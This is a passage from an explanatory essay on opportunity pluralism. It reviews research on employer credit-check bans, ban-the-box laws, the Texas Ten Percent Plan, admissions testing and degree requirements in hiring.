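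However, employment fell in areas with average credit scores between 630 and 650, and Ballance and colleagues found no increase across whole states. They wrote in their draft that the laws "increased" employment in the lowest-scoring areas, but in the abstract of the published version, *No more credit score* (2020), they used the word "shifted", which fits the evidence better. Relative to white people, Black people aged 25 to 54 became one percentage point more likely to be unemployed.

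The evidence for the gains also has weaknesses. When Ballance and colleagues randomly assigned imaginary laws to states that had none, 6 to 8 per cent of the trials produced an effect at least as large as the real one. Credit checks fell by only 7 to 11 per cent, which seems too little to explain such a large change in jobs. Ballance and colleagues reply that their count of checks is noisy and comes from a single credit bureau, and that some industries are exempt. Because they studied areas, they cannot tell whether the new jobs went to residents with bad credit or to their neighbours. They do cite research which found that people who reported trouble paying their bills got jobs faster after a ban. That research detected no effect on minorities, perhaps because the sample was small.

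Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found larger harm to black workers from bans on credit checks. The bans cut black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points and raised the rate of involuntary job loss among newly hired black workers by 4 percentage points. Legislators who expected the bans to narrow the racial gap seem to have been wrong.

### How losing one signal changes the use of others

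Employers that cannot see credit reports rely more on other information to judge who will do the job well. Ballance and colleagues examined 74 million online job advertisements from 2007 to 2014 and found that, after a ban on credit checks, more of the jobs in areas with low credit scores required a degree or previous experience. That would help explain why people with middling credit lost out, since a fair credit record no longer made up for a short work history.

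*Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, by Cortés, Glover and Tasci, also finds that vacancies fell by 5.5 per cent in the occupations that the bans covered, compared with exempt occupations in the same county. Employers hired more people who already had jobs. If they were treating a current job as a sign of reliability, the credit laws made it harder for unemployed people to get hired, though other laws were meant to help them.

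Employers can also use race as a signal of ability. Ballance and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of hiring, in which the employer combines what it believes about a group with what it knows about the individual. Suppose an employer wants people with an ability of at least 48, and believes that one group averages 50 and another 46. If it knows nothing else, it hires everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. If it also has a moderately accurate test, it hires about 61 per cent of the first group and 39 per cent of the second. Taking the test away hurts the second group, even though its members score worse on average.

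Bartik and Nelson stress a different mechanism, which works even if the employer thinks the groups are equally able. They estimate that random errors in interviews and other screening tools are about 60 per cent larger for black applicants. In an invented example, ability averages 50 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of people fall between 40 and 60. Credit reports measure ability with an error of 10 for everyone, while interviews have an error of 10 for white applicants and 16 for black applicants. The employer hires anyone whose expected ability is at least 55.

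If the employer has only the interview, it should expect an applicant's ability to be

50 + *w* × (interview score − 50), where *w* = 10² / (10² + error²).

The weight *w* is 0.5 for white applicants and 0.28 for black applicants, so a white applicant needs an interview score of 60 and a black applicant about 68.

| What the employer sees | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
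| Interview and credit report | 27% | 26% |
| Interview only | 24% | 17% |

The credit report nearly closed the gap because it was equally accurate for both groups. Without it, able black applicants have no convincing way to stand out. The employer in the example also violates Title VII by demanding a higher interview score from black applicants.

The same reasoning suggests that more screening can sometimes help the people it seems to threaten. EconoFact, a website where economists explain policy research, reports that when employers were allowed to test for drugs, the employment of low-skilled black men rose by 7 to 30 per cent. This is probably because employers without a test had been using race to guess who used drugs.

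Bartik and Nelson's results also weaken the claim that credit checks are arbitrary. If new hires lose their jobs more often once employers stop seeing credit reports, the reports probably contained some useful information. That would move credit checks closer to the legitimate side of Fishkin's chart, though not necessarily far enough to justify their use by most employers.

### Ban the box and race

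Employers have a similar reason to guess about criminal records. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested whether they do by sending about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there. They assigned race and criminal history at random so they could compare otherwise identical applications, and counted the replies.

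Before "ban the box" laws stopped employers from asking about convictions on job applications, employers called back white applicants slightly more often than black ones. After the laws, the gap was more than four times as large, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *Starr and Agan find that 'ban the box' laws may increase employment discrimination*. This is strong evidence that employers changed how they treated applications, because race and criminal history were randomly assigned. However, the study covers only young men in two places, and it measured callbacks, not hires.

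In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, Doleac and Hansen (2020) compared employment in places with and without ban-the-box laws, using the fact that states and cities adopted them at different times. In the working-paper version, the laws reduced the chance of having a job by 3.4 percentage points for young black men without a college degree, and by 2.3 points for similar Hispanic men. PBS reported that older black men with little education and highly educated black women gained, and that the harm to young men was greater where unemployment was high. This pattern fits the idea that employers were avoiding the people they thought most likely to have a recent conviction. In *Does "Ban the Box" Do More Harm Than Good?* (2016), Doleac called for repealing the laws.

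The finding on employment is now in doubt. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, found that Doleac and Hansen had recorded some of the laws incorrectly. After Burton and Wasser corrected the errors, data from one government survey, the Current Population Survey, still gave about the same result, but data from another, the American Community Survey, no longer showed any effect. The American Community Survey is much larger, so it should have been more likely to detect an effect of the size found in the Current Population Survey. Burton and Wasser could not fully explain the disagreement. Their study does not affect the field experiment's results, so it remains likely that some employers discriminate more when they can't ask about convictions. It is unclear whether this leaves fewer young black men in work.

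Noah Zatz, a law professor at UCLA, argues in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part I* that even if ban-the-box laws lead to fewer interviews for black applicants without criminal records, the blame belongs to employers who stereotype them, not to the laws that reveal the stereotype. He is right about blame, but legislators also have to predict what employers will do, because young men without records would still get fewer interviews, whoever is at fault.

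Zatz is more persuasive when he complains, in the last part of his series, that critics ignore cumulative harm. Pager's earlier experiment, which ban-the-box campaigners often cited, shows what he may have in mind. She found that 34 per cent of white applicants without a criminal record got callbacks, compared with 17 per cent of those with a record. The figures for black applicants were 14 and 5 per cent, so black men with a record, who faced both disadvantages, had by far the worst chances.

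Suppose 1,000 black men apply for jobs and 300 of them have criminal records. At Pager's rates, employers call back 98 of the men without records and 15 of those with them. If employers can't ask about records and call back 10 per cent of everyone, the men without records get 70 callbacks and the men with records get 30. Black applicants lose 13 callbacks overall, but the men with records get twice as many as before. A study that measured only the racial gap would miss that gain. Some of the gain will disappear when employers ask about convictions at the interview, but the men without records won't get back the interviews they lost.

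### Whether the market would have solved the problem

Some economists would say none of these laws was needed. If employers reject good workers for no good reason, a competitor can hire them, perhaps for lower wages, and make more money. Other firms will copy that competitor or lose business, and the practice will die out. Gary Becker's work on the economics of discrimination is the classic source for this argument.

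Fishkin replies that people made the same argument against Title VII, and that it is an objection to all discrimination law. This is a good answer to someone who supports Title VII but opposes the credit laws on this ground, though it gives someone who opposes both no reason to reconsider.

His account of cheap screening offers a better reply. A competitor profits from hiring people with poor credit only if it can identify the good workers among them affordably. When every vacancy attracts seven applicants, an employer can fill its posts without considering people with poor credit, so it has little to gain from screening more carefully. They may therefore remain shut out for as long as jobs are scarce, even though each firm is behaving sensibly. The share of employers using credit checks fell from 60 per cent in 2010 to 47 per cent in 2012, but several states passed their credit-check laws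 in those years, so the fall may not be evidence for Becker's side.

If credit checks save employers money, banning them costs employers money, and they will pass on some of that cost by advertising fewer jobs or using other crude rules. Fishkin expected "ban the box" laws to impose search costs, but he didn't consider that employers might avoid those costs by using race to guess who has a criminal record.

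### What the evidence does to the principle

For Fishkin, the case for any law depends partly on its effects, so evidence that a law works badly does not refute the anti-bottleneck principle. Someone who accepts the principle can oppose credit-check bans because they tighten the bottleneck of race, which is more severe than the credit-history bottleneck they loosen.

But the evidence does count against Fishkin's claim that the arguments about race and the arguments about everybody else are "deeply complementary". He thought that credit and criminal record checks added to the difficulties of black Americans, so restricting the checks would help people of every race and black people in particular. That was true of the diploma requirement at Duke Power, which did little to predict performance and which the Court removed. However, a practice can exclude more black people than white people and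 still leave black applicants better off than the method that replaces it, and this appears to be the case with credit reports.

The principle would also be too easy to defend, and would give a legislature little guidance, if its supporters could blame every failure on the choice of remedy. It would be seriously undermined if employers always replaced a forbidden requirement with another that was as strict, as common and hard for the same people to meet. The results so far are less damaging. People in the areas with the worst credit seem to have gained jobs, and those who lost out were partly a different group. Whether the structure as a whole became more plural depends on what employers used instead. Ballance and colleagues found a shift towards degrees and experience, which many employers already demanded.

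This suggests that a legislature should ask what employers will look at next before it takes a signal away. The legislature could also change employers' reasons for wanting the signal. Agan and Starr concluded that ban the box on its own is counterproductive for reducing racial gaps in employment. They suggested combining it with larger tax credits for firms that hire people with records, or with better enforcement of the laws against racial discrimination, rather than simply abandoning it.

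Tax credits are the easier of the two remedies, because they give employers a reason to want applicants they would otherwise avoid. Agan and Starr admit that enforcing discrimination law has always been difficult. Rejecting a man because his name suggests that he is black, and that he might therefore have a criminal record, is disparate treatment, which remains illegal whatever happens to disparate impact law. But a real applicant sees only that nobody called him back, and researchers needed thousands of invented applications to detect the pattern.

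## The Texas Ten Percent Plan and other routes into selective universities

Credit-check bans and ban-the-box laws took information away from gatekeepers, who then looked for substitutes. In 1997 Texas tried to loosen a bottleneck differently, through what became known as the Texas Ten Percent Plan. The state kept the existing competition for places at its public universities and added a second route for students who finished near the top of their high school class.

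### From Hopwood to automatic admission

The University of Texas at Austin (UT) is the state's most selective public university. Until 1996 it chose students mainly by class rank and SAT or ACT scores, and gave some preference to applicants from under-represented racial groups. Alon and Tienda, in *Diversity, Opportunity, and the Shifting Meritocracy in Higher Education*, found that selective colleges relied increasingly on test scores during the 1980s and 1990s, which made it hard to admit a diverse class without racial preferences. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled in *Hopwood v. Texas* that UT could not consider race.

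The state legislature responded in May 1997 with a law that guaranteed students in the top 10 per cent of their Texas high school class a place at any public university in the state. The high school calculates the ranking at the end of the junior year, the third of four, and test scores don't affect eligibility. Black, Denning and Rothstein explain in *Winners and Losers?* (2020) that the guarantee mattered mainly at UT because the other campuses already accepted nearly everyone who ranked so high. Applicants outside the top tenth still competed on scores, rank, essays and activities, but for fewer places.

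Before the Ten Percent Plan, most UT undergraduates came from about a tenth of the state's high schools. Suppose a university has 20 places for the graduates of two schools, each with 100 students in its final year. If it admits the 20 students with the highest test scores, 18 might come from the school in a rich suburb and two from the school in a poor district. If it admits the top tenth of each class, ten come from each school, so eight more students from the poor district get places without the university considering race. Legislators expected the plan to produce a more diverse class because Texas schools were so segregated. In the late 1990s the average student attended a school that was 12 per cent black, while the average black student attended one that was 37 per cent black.

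The plan changed who applied more than it changed whom UT would accept. Niu and Tienda (2008), in *Minority Student Academic Performance under the Uniform Admission Law*, report that UT was already admitting over 93 per cent of applicants from the top tenth of their class before the plan. Many students with that rank had never applied, and under the old rules they could not easily judge their chances. The new rule was simple, and the law required that every high school display a sign explaining it and that the parents of every qualifying student receive a letter. UT's applicants came from 616 high schools in 1996 and 853 in 2008. On The Inequality Podcast, Fishkin mentioned the economist Caroline Hoxby's research on students who are fully qualified for competitive colleges but don't apply.

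Some students couldn't afford to take up a guaranteed place. From 1998 UT offered scholarships at about 40 high schools, later 60, that had sent few students to college. More top-ranked students then enrolled from those schools, while the numbers from other poor schools stayed low. Daugherty, Martorell and McFarlin found that, in one large urban district, eligibility for automatic admission raised enrolment at the state's leading universities. But the effect was concentrated in schools that already sent many students to college, so the plan may have done little for the most disadvantaged schools.

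### A second measure of merit

As with hiring tests, Fishkin would accept slightly less accurate predictions so that less depends on one score, and he would prefer that universities use a second measure of merit alongside test scores. Suppose a class admitted on test scores alone would have a first-year grade average of 3.30 out of 4, and a class admitted on both test scores and high school rank would average 3.25. The average would be 0.05 lower, but a high test score would no longer be the only way in.

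Class rank also reduces the advantage that parents can buy with a house in a middle-class neighbourhood. Living near an excellent school helps a child at every stage of a statewide contest, but when class rank counts, she also has to compete against stronger classmates. Fishkin therefore values class rank more than its predictive power alone would suggest.

Critics complain that the plan makes admission harder for students at well-resourced schools (The Texas Tribune, 2024). The complaint has some merit, because a girl who ranks fifteenth out of 100 at a very demanding school may know more calculus than the top student at a weak one, and her rank depends on who her classmates are. How much the plan wrongs her depends on what she loses by going elsewhere, while the university's loss depends on how well the students admitted in her place perform.

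### How students with lower scores performed

Niu and Tienda examined the records of 75,360 students who entered UT from Texas public high schools between 1990 and 2003. They compared black and Hispanic students from the top tenth of their high school classes, whose share of UT's entering class grew under the plan, with white students from below the top fifth, whose share shrank.

The white students had higher test scores throughout, but for most of the period the Hispanic students' first-year grades were about 0.3 points higher. Results for black students were similar, though there were too few of them for stable yearly figures. The grade advantage disappeared after 2000, when UT became much more selective in admitting students without the guarantee. By 2003 the white students in the comparison averaged 1250 on the SAT, up from 1158 in 1997. They scored about 160 points higher than the Hispanic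 students but earned roughly the same first-year grades.

A second comparison was between top-tenth students from the scholarship schools and students from outside the top fifth at "feeder" schools, the 28 high schools that sent the most students to UT and its main public rival, Texas A&M. In 2000 the scholarship-school students scored 152 points lower on the SAT but earned first-year grades 0.13 points higher. They were about 8 per cent less likely to graduate in four years. By 2003 the SAT gap had grown to 257 points, and the scholarship-school students' grades were 0.25 points lower.

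These figures are evidence against the charge that the plan filled UT with students who could not do the work. They also show that SAT scores help predict grades. A 100-point difference in scores went with a difference of about 0.15 points in first-year grades, though scores mattered less by the fourth year. The type of high school mattered more. Niu and Tienda estimate that the black and Hispanic students from the top tenth of their classes would have earned first-year grades 0.3 to 0.4 points higher if they had attended high schools as affluent as those of the white students.

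The study covers only students who enrolled, so it cannot show what happened to those UT turned away. Niu and Tienda argue that this makes their comparison demanding, because the lower-ranked students who still got in were unusually strong.

### What happened to the students who lost places

Black and colleagues followed both groups, using state records of everyone who graduated from a Texas public high school between 1996 and 2002. The records did not give class rank before the plan began, so the researchers trained a statistical model on later students, whose eligibility they knew. They then used test scores, courses and absences to estimate how likely each earlier student was to have been in the top tenth.

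They then picked out one group of students who were probably in the top tenth of their class at schools that had sent few people to UT, and another of good but lower-ranked students at schools that had sent many. They compared the change in each group's results after 1997 with the change among above-average students whose chances of entering UT had hardly moved. The table gives the plan's estimated effects in percentage points.

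| | Students likely to gain access | Students likely to lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at UT | +5.3 | −3.7 |
| Enrolled at any public four-year college in Texas | +6.6 | −0.6 |
| Earned a UT degree within six years | +3.9 | −2.1 |
| Earned a degree from any public college in Texas within six years | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The first group became more likely to go to college and more likely to finish. About 74 per cent of the extra students whom the plan brought to UT graduated there, close to the university's average. The second group went to other four-year colleges or to community colleges, and graduated about as often as before. The figures imply that only 57 per cent of those displaced would have graduated from UT.

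The evidence on pay is weaker. By one measure, the first group earned about 5.5 per cent more nine to eleven years after high school, but other measures showed no clear gain, and the effect had disappeared by years thirteen to fifteen. The abstract of the version Black and colleagues published in 2023 mentions gains only in enrolment and graduation. Neither version found that the second group earned less.

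This is encouraging for opportunity pluralism, because the students who lost places at UT had other routes to a degree and suffered little measurable harm. But the margin of error around the change of −0.1 points would allow a fall of about 1.3 points, which is a third of the 3.7-point drop in the share with a place at UT. Black and colleagues also cannot tell whether the first group benefited from UT itself or from attending college at all. They suspect that students from richer schools have families and mentors who can make up for a less selective college.

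California's comparable policy gave students in the top 4 per cent of each high school an advantage in admission to the University of California. The economist Zachary Bleemer compared applicants who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. According to Black and colleagues, he found that getting into a more selective campus helped the students who qualified. His design gives a cleaner comparison than that of Black and colleagues, but provides less evidence about the students the policy displaced.

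### Families who choose an easier school

If rank within a school decides who gets into UT, a family can improve its child's chances by choosing a school with weaker students. In *Jockeying for Position*, Cullen, Long and Reback (2011) found that as many as 25 per cent of students with both a reason and an opportunity to do this enrolled in a different high school, usually their neighbourhood school instead of a more competitive magnet school. Few students were in that position, though, and Black and colleagues cite a later estimate by Cullen of only 211 students per year's class statewide.

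A pluralist might welcome some of these moves, because they weaken the idea that an ambitious child must attend one of a few schools. But the students who moved typically pushed a minority student out of the top tenth, which reduced the minority share of those who qualified. At this scale the effect was small, but it could grow as admission becomes harder to win.

### The cut-off in Austin

The guarantee was so popular that it soon left UT little room to admit anyone else. Students admitted under it made up 41 per cent of the university's freshmen from Texas high schools in 1998 and 70 per cent by 2003. In 2009 the legislature allowed UT, alone among the state's universities, to set a tighter cut-off, provided that automatic admission still filled 75 per cent of the places for Texas residents. Residents must make up 90 per cent of first-year students (UT News, 2021), so the guarantee fills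 a little over two thirds of the class. UT chooses the remaining students by holistic review, in which readers weigh grades, essays, activities and other parts of the application together.

UT Austin guaranteed admission to students in the top 9 per cent of their high school class for entry in 2012, the top 7 or 8 per cent from 2013 to 2018, and the top 6 per cent from 2019 to 2025 (UT Austin, letter to the state's education commissioner, 2025). For entry in 2026 and 2027, the cut-off is the top 5 per cent (UT Austin, *Review & Decision Process*). In a class of 400, the guarantee now covers 20 students, half as many as under the original law. Students in the rest of the top tenth can still claim a place at any other public university in Texas (Research for Action, *Texas Top 10 Rule*, 2026).

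The cut-off has tightened because applications have grown much faster than the university. UT received about 51,000 applications in 2017, when it decided to move the cut-off from 7 to 6 per cent, and 73,000 in 2024, when it announced the move to 5. For the class that entered in 2026, it received 98,841 applications and enrolled 9,487 freshmen, according to UT News' *UT Sets Academic Performance Records* (2026). Applications had risen by 64.5 per cent in five years.

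As the cutoff for automatic admission gets stricter, class rank starts to resemble the kind of bottleneck it was meant to loosen. A student can lose her guarantee because of one poor term at fifteen, and she has no chance to improve her rank after the junior year. High schools have wide freedom in calculating rank. Some give extra weight to advanced courses, and some count physical education. A student near the cutoff therefore has a reason to choose courses for their effect on her average.

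### Whether to keep the tests

While Texas was adding a route that ignored test scores, many other colleges were becoming test-optional, letting applicants choose whether to submit their scores. This change began before the COVID-19 pandemic, but the pandemic accelerated it by making the tests hard to take, according to Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria. The University of California and California State University stopped considering scores altogether.

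Several selective universities have since restored their test requirements. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology did so in 2022, and Dartmouth, Yale, Brown, Harvard and UT announced in 2024 that they would too. At UT, even students with guaranteed places must submit scores, although the scores cannot affect their admission to the university.

Part of the case for restoring the tests is that scores help predict college grades. Friedman and Sacerdote analysed admissions and transcript records from several "Ivy-Plus" colleges, a group made up of the Ivy League and a few similarly selective private colleges. Among students of the same race, sex and family income or background, a difference in test scores went with a difference in first-year college grades four times as large as an equivalent difference in high school grades did, with each difference measured relative to how widely the scores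 or grades vary. Disadvantaged students did not do better than their scores predicted.

Niu and Tienda describe high school grades as the better predictor, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Nearly everyone admitted to an Ivy-Plus college has excellent grades, so grades do little to distinguish between them. UT in the 1990s admitted students with a much wider range of class ranks. Class rank also compares students who had the same teachers, while an A average may mean different things at different schools. A university should therefore be cautious about relying on another university's conclusion about which measure works best.

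Supporters of tests also argue that a score can reveal talent that nothing else in the application shows. At the Texas scholarship schools, students who took the SAT between 1993 and 2003 averaged 798, compared with 1061 at the feeder schools. A student from a scholarship school who scored 1250 would stand out to an admissions officer who knew these averages, even though the same score would be unremarkable at an Ivy League college. Under a test-optional policy, the student might withhold the score because it was below the college's average. Dartmouth gave this as a reason for restoring its test requirement, after finding that some disadvantaged applicants had withheld scores that would have helped them.

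Dropping a test clearly helps a student with excellent grades who tests badly. But a college with ten applicants for every place still has to reject nine of them, and it will choose using grades, recommendations, essays and activities. Parents can pay for help with an essay as well as for a mathematics tutor, and a summer research project or years of violin lessons may cost more than either. A test can also give a second chance to a student who did badly at fifteen and has since caught up, because a new score can replace an old one while an old grade stays on the record. She would lose that chance if every college ignored scores.

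The effect of an admissions measure therefore depends largely on whether it is an alternative or an extra requirement. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, 100 have a very high class rank, 100 have a very high test score, and 40 have both. If a university accepts either achievement, 160 applicants qualify, 60 of them by rank alone and 60 by score alone. If it requires both, only 40 qualify. According to The EDU Ledger, a study found that adding test scores to the requirements for automatic admission in Texas might raise average performance but "severely reduces both minority and low-income representation".

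The Manhattan Institute's *Why “Percent Plans” for University Admissions Aren’t a Colorblind Success* argues that admissions should include SAT or ACT scores, because the aim should be equal opportunity and student success. A pluralist can agree that scores are useful but still object to every applicant needing a good one. She also wouldn't want every university to follow Texas. The country's colleges offer more routes if some require tests, some ignore them and some admit anyone with a high enough class rank.

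Since July 2026, Texas public universities have also been able to consider the Classic Learning Test for applicants who do not qualify for automatic admission (Ardary 2026, *Texas approves use of new test for public university admissions*). A new test opens another path if it rewards abilities that the SAT and ACT overlook. But a recent report found less evidence that the Classic Learning Test's scores predict success in college (Priest 2026, *Conservative-favored college entrance exams allowed in Texas*). That would be a reason not to require the test, though an optional test that few colleges rely on can do little harm.

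### Admissions after the 2023 ruling on race

After the Supreme Court allowed racial preferences in a 2003 case from Michigan, UT again considered race in its holistic review. The Court upheld that practice in *Fisher v. University of Texas* in 2016. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which in effect ended such programmes at American colleges. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a college may still consider what an applicant says about how race has affected her life, if she connects it to her character or abilities. He warned colleges not to use essays to bring back the forbidden preferences.

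The ruling makes class-rank plans more attractive to colleges that want a diverse class, but Texas's experience suggests the gains would be modest. Minority enrolment at UT seems to have dipped when the plan began and risen later, but Black students made up only 3 to 5 per cent of freshmen throughout the years that Niu and Tienda studied. Such plans also depend on segregated high schools, and they do nothing for graduate schools or for private colleges that take one or two students from any given school.

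Many of the plan's beneficiaries were white, as were many of those who benefited from the end of Duke Power's diploma rule. The students whom Black and colleagues identified as likely to gain access belonged to racial minorities more often than UT students did, but less often than Texas high school graduates as a whole. This is a shortcoming to someone who judges the plan as a replacement for affirmative action. Under Fishkin's theory, the plan also succeeds when it admits a white student from a school that had never sent anyone to UT.

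Fishkin does not think class rank makes affirmative action unnecessary. He said on The Inequality Podcast that affirmative action has a place in giving a chance to people whose upbringing has not given them one. Colleges have not been allowed to use racial preferences since 2023, but they can still rely less on criteria that favour the children of highly educated parents and prefer applicants from poor families or poor schools. Applicants may still write about race in their essays, which makes the essay, and the help some applicants get in writing it, more important.

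### Admitting more students

Every rule described so far allocates a fixed number of places. On the podcast, Durlauf said there was no reason why Yale or the University of Chicago couldn't be substantially larger, and that this rarely comes up in debates about affirmative action. Fishkin agreed that adding places at colleges that offer an especially good education would be a "direct loosening of that constraint".

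UT enlarged its freshman class between 2000 and 2002, and students from the second tenth of their high school classes kept about a quarter of the places even as more students claimed guaranteed admission. When UT returned to its former size in 2003, their share fell, and the share from outside the top fifth dropped from about 15 per cent to 8. The growing number of students with guaranteed places explains part of the fall, but the extra places had clearly protected some students without the guarantee.

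Expanding enough to restore the original 10 per cent cut-off would be very hard at a university as popular as UT. The current rules imply that UT admits about 6,400 of its 9,487 freshmen automatically. If the next 5 per cent of each high school class accepted places at the same rate, restoring the cut-off would raise that number to about 12,800. To keep the same shares for everyone else, UT would then need a freshman class of about 19,000. It would also need far more teachers, laboratories and housing, and the state would have to pay for many of them. Wealthy private universities with small classes have less excuse for not expanding.

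Part of what a selective university offers is also positional. A larger Yale could teach more people well, but its degree would impress employers less if far more job applicants had one. Only Yale's existing graduates have a good reason to oppose expansion for this reason, since good teaching does not lose its value when more people receive it.

A legislature could instead spend the money on less selective universities, so that students lose less when UT rejects them. Fishkin and Durlauf both worried about a growing gap between what the richest institutions can offer and what the rest can. Durlauf cited research by Bleemer and Sarah Quincy on how public funding has shifted towards the most elite public universities. The students displaced from UT in the late 1990s could go to other Texas colleges that served them about as well. If those colleges fall further behind, they may not serve the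 next students UT turns away as well.

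## Degree requirements for jobs that did not need them

Students who lost places at UT could usually study somewhere else. About 62 per cent of Americans have no bachelor's degree from any college, and many employers will not consider them for jobs that people without degrees used to do. Researchers call the spread of these requirements "degree inflation".

### How the degree became a requirement

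In 1960 only 8 per cent of Americans had graduated from college, so an employer that required degrees for clerical jobs would have struggled to fill them. By 2022 the share was 38 per cent. Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024), in *Skills-Based Hiring*, a report by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, argue that the number of graduates grew much faster than the number of jobs that needed them. Employers began to ask for degrees "simply because they could". A degree suggested persistence and general ability, and asking for one quickly reduced the number of applications to consider.

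In 2015, 67 per cent of advertisements for production supervisors asked for a four-year degree, but only 16 per cent of working supervisors had one, according to *Why requiring college degrees for jobs that don't need them* (2023). The figures come from *Dismissed by Degrees*, an earlier Harvard report, which found that employers were passing over people with relevant experience and then complaining that the jobs were hard to fill. The gap does not prove the requirement was arbitrary, because some supervisors had started decades earlier, when graduates were scarcer, and their factories may since have installed equipment that takes more technical knowledge to run.

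Degree inflation also reinforces itself. When enough employers ask for degrees, young people who would rather start work go to college to protect their prospects, and the extra graduates make it easier for other employers to ask for degrees too. Sigelman and colleagues point out that many graduates now hold jobs their parents could have got without paying for college. For these graduates, the degree is largely a positional good.

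Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 19.3 per cent of American job postings required at least a bachelor's degree in November 2025, up from 16.6 per cent two years earlier. About half listed no educational requirement. Degree requirements are more common at large firms, where Sigelman and colleagues found that 42 per cent of roles required a bachelor's degree when they first appeared in the data.

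The recent rise may not mean degree inflation has returned. When Indeed Hiring Lab held the mix of job titles at its 2019 level, the share of postings requiring a degree rose only from 18.5 per cent in March 2024 to 18.6 per cent in November 2025, after several years of decline. The requirement appeared in 43.7 per cent of postings in Washington, D.C., and 11.3 per cent in Mississippi, mostly because the two places have different kinds of jobs.

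### Who has a degree

A degree requirement would do less damage if young people from all backgrounds were equally likely to meet it. In *Indicators of Higher Education Equity in the United States*, Simone and Brunt (2026) estimated how many young people who still depend on their parents have a bachelor's degree by age 24. The last column gives each group's share of the degrees they earned.

| Family income | Degree by 24, 1970 | Degree by 24, 2023 | Share of degrees, 2023 |
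|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 6% | 14% | 11% |
| Second quarter | 11% | 25% | 17% |
| Third quarter | 15% | 50% | 34% |
| Highest quarter | 40% | 58% | 38% |

If an employer adds a degree requirement to a job for young people, the share of eligible applicants from the poorest quarter of families falls from about one in four to one in nine. In 1970 the requirement mainly separated the richest quarter of families from everyone else, but now it separates the richer half from the poorer half.

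College Board's *Education Pays 2026* (2026) reports that among students with similar SAT scores, those from richer neighbourhoods are more likely to go to college. Differences in school achievement therefore explain only part of the gap in college attendance between richer and poorer neighbourhoods.

Fishkin would say that the degree requirement, a qualification bottleneck, reinforces the larger bottleneck of class. Money helps people get degrees, degrees help them earn money, and they spend some of that money on their own children's education. In his book he also considers children from rich families who are not suited to college. They can usually get a degree, but they may never seriously consider a life that doesn't require one.

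### Cheaper college and later entry

Lowering the price of college is the obvious way to help people through the degree bottleneck. Simone and Brunt report that average college costs rose two and a half times between 1974 and 2024, after inflation. A year of college costs a low-income student 119 per cent of family income even after grants, compared with 15 per cent for a student from the richest quarter.

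Many poorer students who start college leave without a degree, so getting them in isn't enough. Among dependent students who started at a two-year or four-year college in 2011–12, 27 per cent of those from the poorest quarter had a bachelor's degree within six years, compared with 69 per cent of those from the richest. Another 38 per cent of the poorest group had left with no qualification. These students had paid for part of an education but still could not apply for jobs that required a degree.

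Community colleges are cheaper, and they let people return to education after a bad start. On The Inequality Podcast, Fishkin said he had become especially passionate about the age at which people can enter higher education or a career. He wants it to be easy to transfer from a two-year college to another kind of institution, or to return to study after years of work. Simone and Brunt report that 36 per cent of people who earn bachelor's degrees in the United States are over 25. The table above stops at 24, so it leaves out anyone from a poor family who graduates later.

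Cheaper college has the same drawback as free English lessons. If it produced another million graduates, employers might require degrees for more jobs, and people without degrees would be worse off unless they had other ways to qualify for those jobs.

### State governments drop the requirement

Governments are large employers, and they rely on degrees more than private firms do. In *How State Governments Can Fight Degree Inflation*, Cooper writes that 63 per cent of state and local government workers have a bachelor's degree, compared with 39 per cent of private-sector workers. Governments are also more likely than private firms to require a degree for the same occupation.

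Maryland announced in March 2022 that it would drop the degree requirement for thousands of state jobs. By November 2024, 25 states had adopted similar policies, 13 under Republican governors and 12 under Democrats. *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* (Heck, Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 1.4 million job postings by these states. It used differences in when the states acted to estimate that the share of postings with a degree requirement fell by 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points for each year a policy was in force.

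This estimate assumes that the timing of the policies was effectively random. If states that were already relaxing their requirements acted first, it overstates the policies' effect. Three of the four researchers also work for Opportunity@Work, which campaigns for workers without degrees and helped Maryland carry out its policy. Brookings' *States are leading the effort to remove degree requirements from government jobs* found a larger change among better-paid state jobs. Among postings that paid more than the national median, the share requiring a degree fell from 51.1 per cent in the year before the policies to 41.8 per cent in the year after.

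States could drop more of their degree requirements. *Hochul expands access to state jobs by removing degree-only requirements* (2025) reports that New York began accepting experience in place of a degree for nearly 800 job titles in October 2025. The Texas State Auditor's Office's *Report on Expanding State Job Opportunities for Individuals Without a Bachelor's Degree* (2026) reviewed 336 groups of state jobs and found that laws and regulations required a degree for only 31.

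### Whether employers hired different people

Dropping a degree requirement from a job advertisement does not necessarily change who gets hired. Sigelman and colleagues tested this with 316 million online advertisements and the career histories of about 65 million American workers. They identified about 770,000 roles at large firms, defining a role as one occupation at one employer. Between 2014 and 2023, employers dropped the degree requirement from about 27,000 of these roles. For 11,332 of those, the researchers could see who got the job before and after the change, and they compared these roles with similar ones at similar firms.

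The share of new hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Only 3.6 per cent of all roles had dropped the requirement, so the effect on the whole labour market was far smaller:

77 million hires a year × 3.6% × 3.5% ≈ 97,000 hires

That is fewer than one hire in 700. The estimate is rough because it applies results from large firms to every employer in the country.

Firms varied widely around this average. About 37 per cent, including Walmart, Apple and General Motors, made a lasting change and hired 18 per cent more people without degrees into these roles. Another 45 per cent, including Bank of America, Amazon and Oracle, changed their advertisements but hardly changed whom they hired. The remaining 18 per cent, including Nike, Uber and Delta Air Lines, hired more people without degrees at first and then went back to their old pattern.

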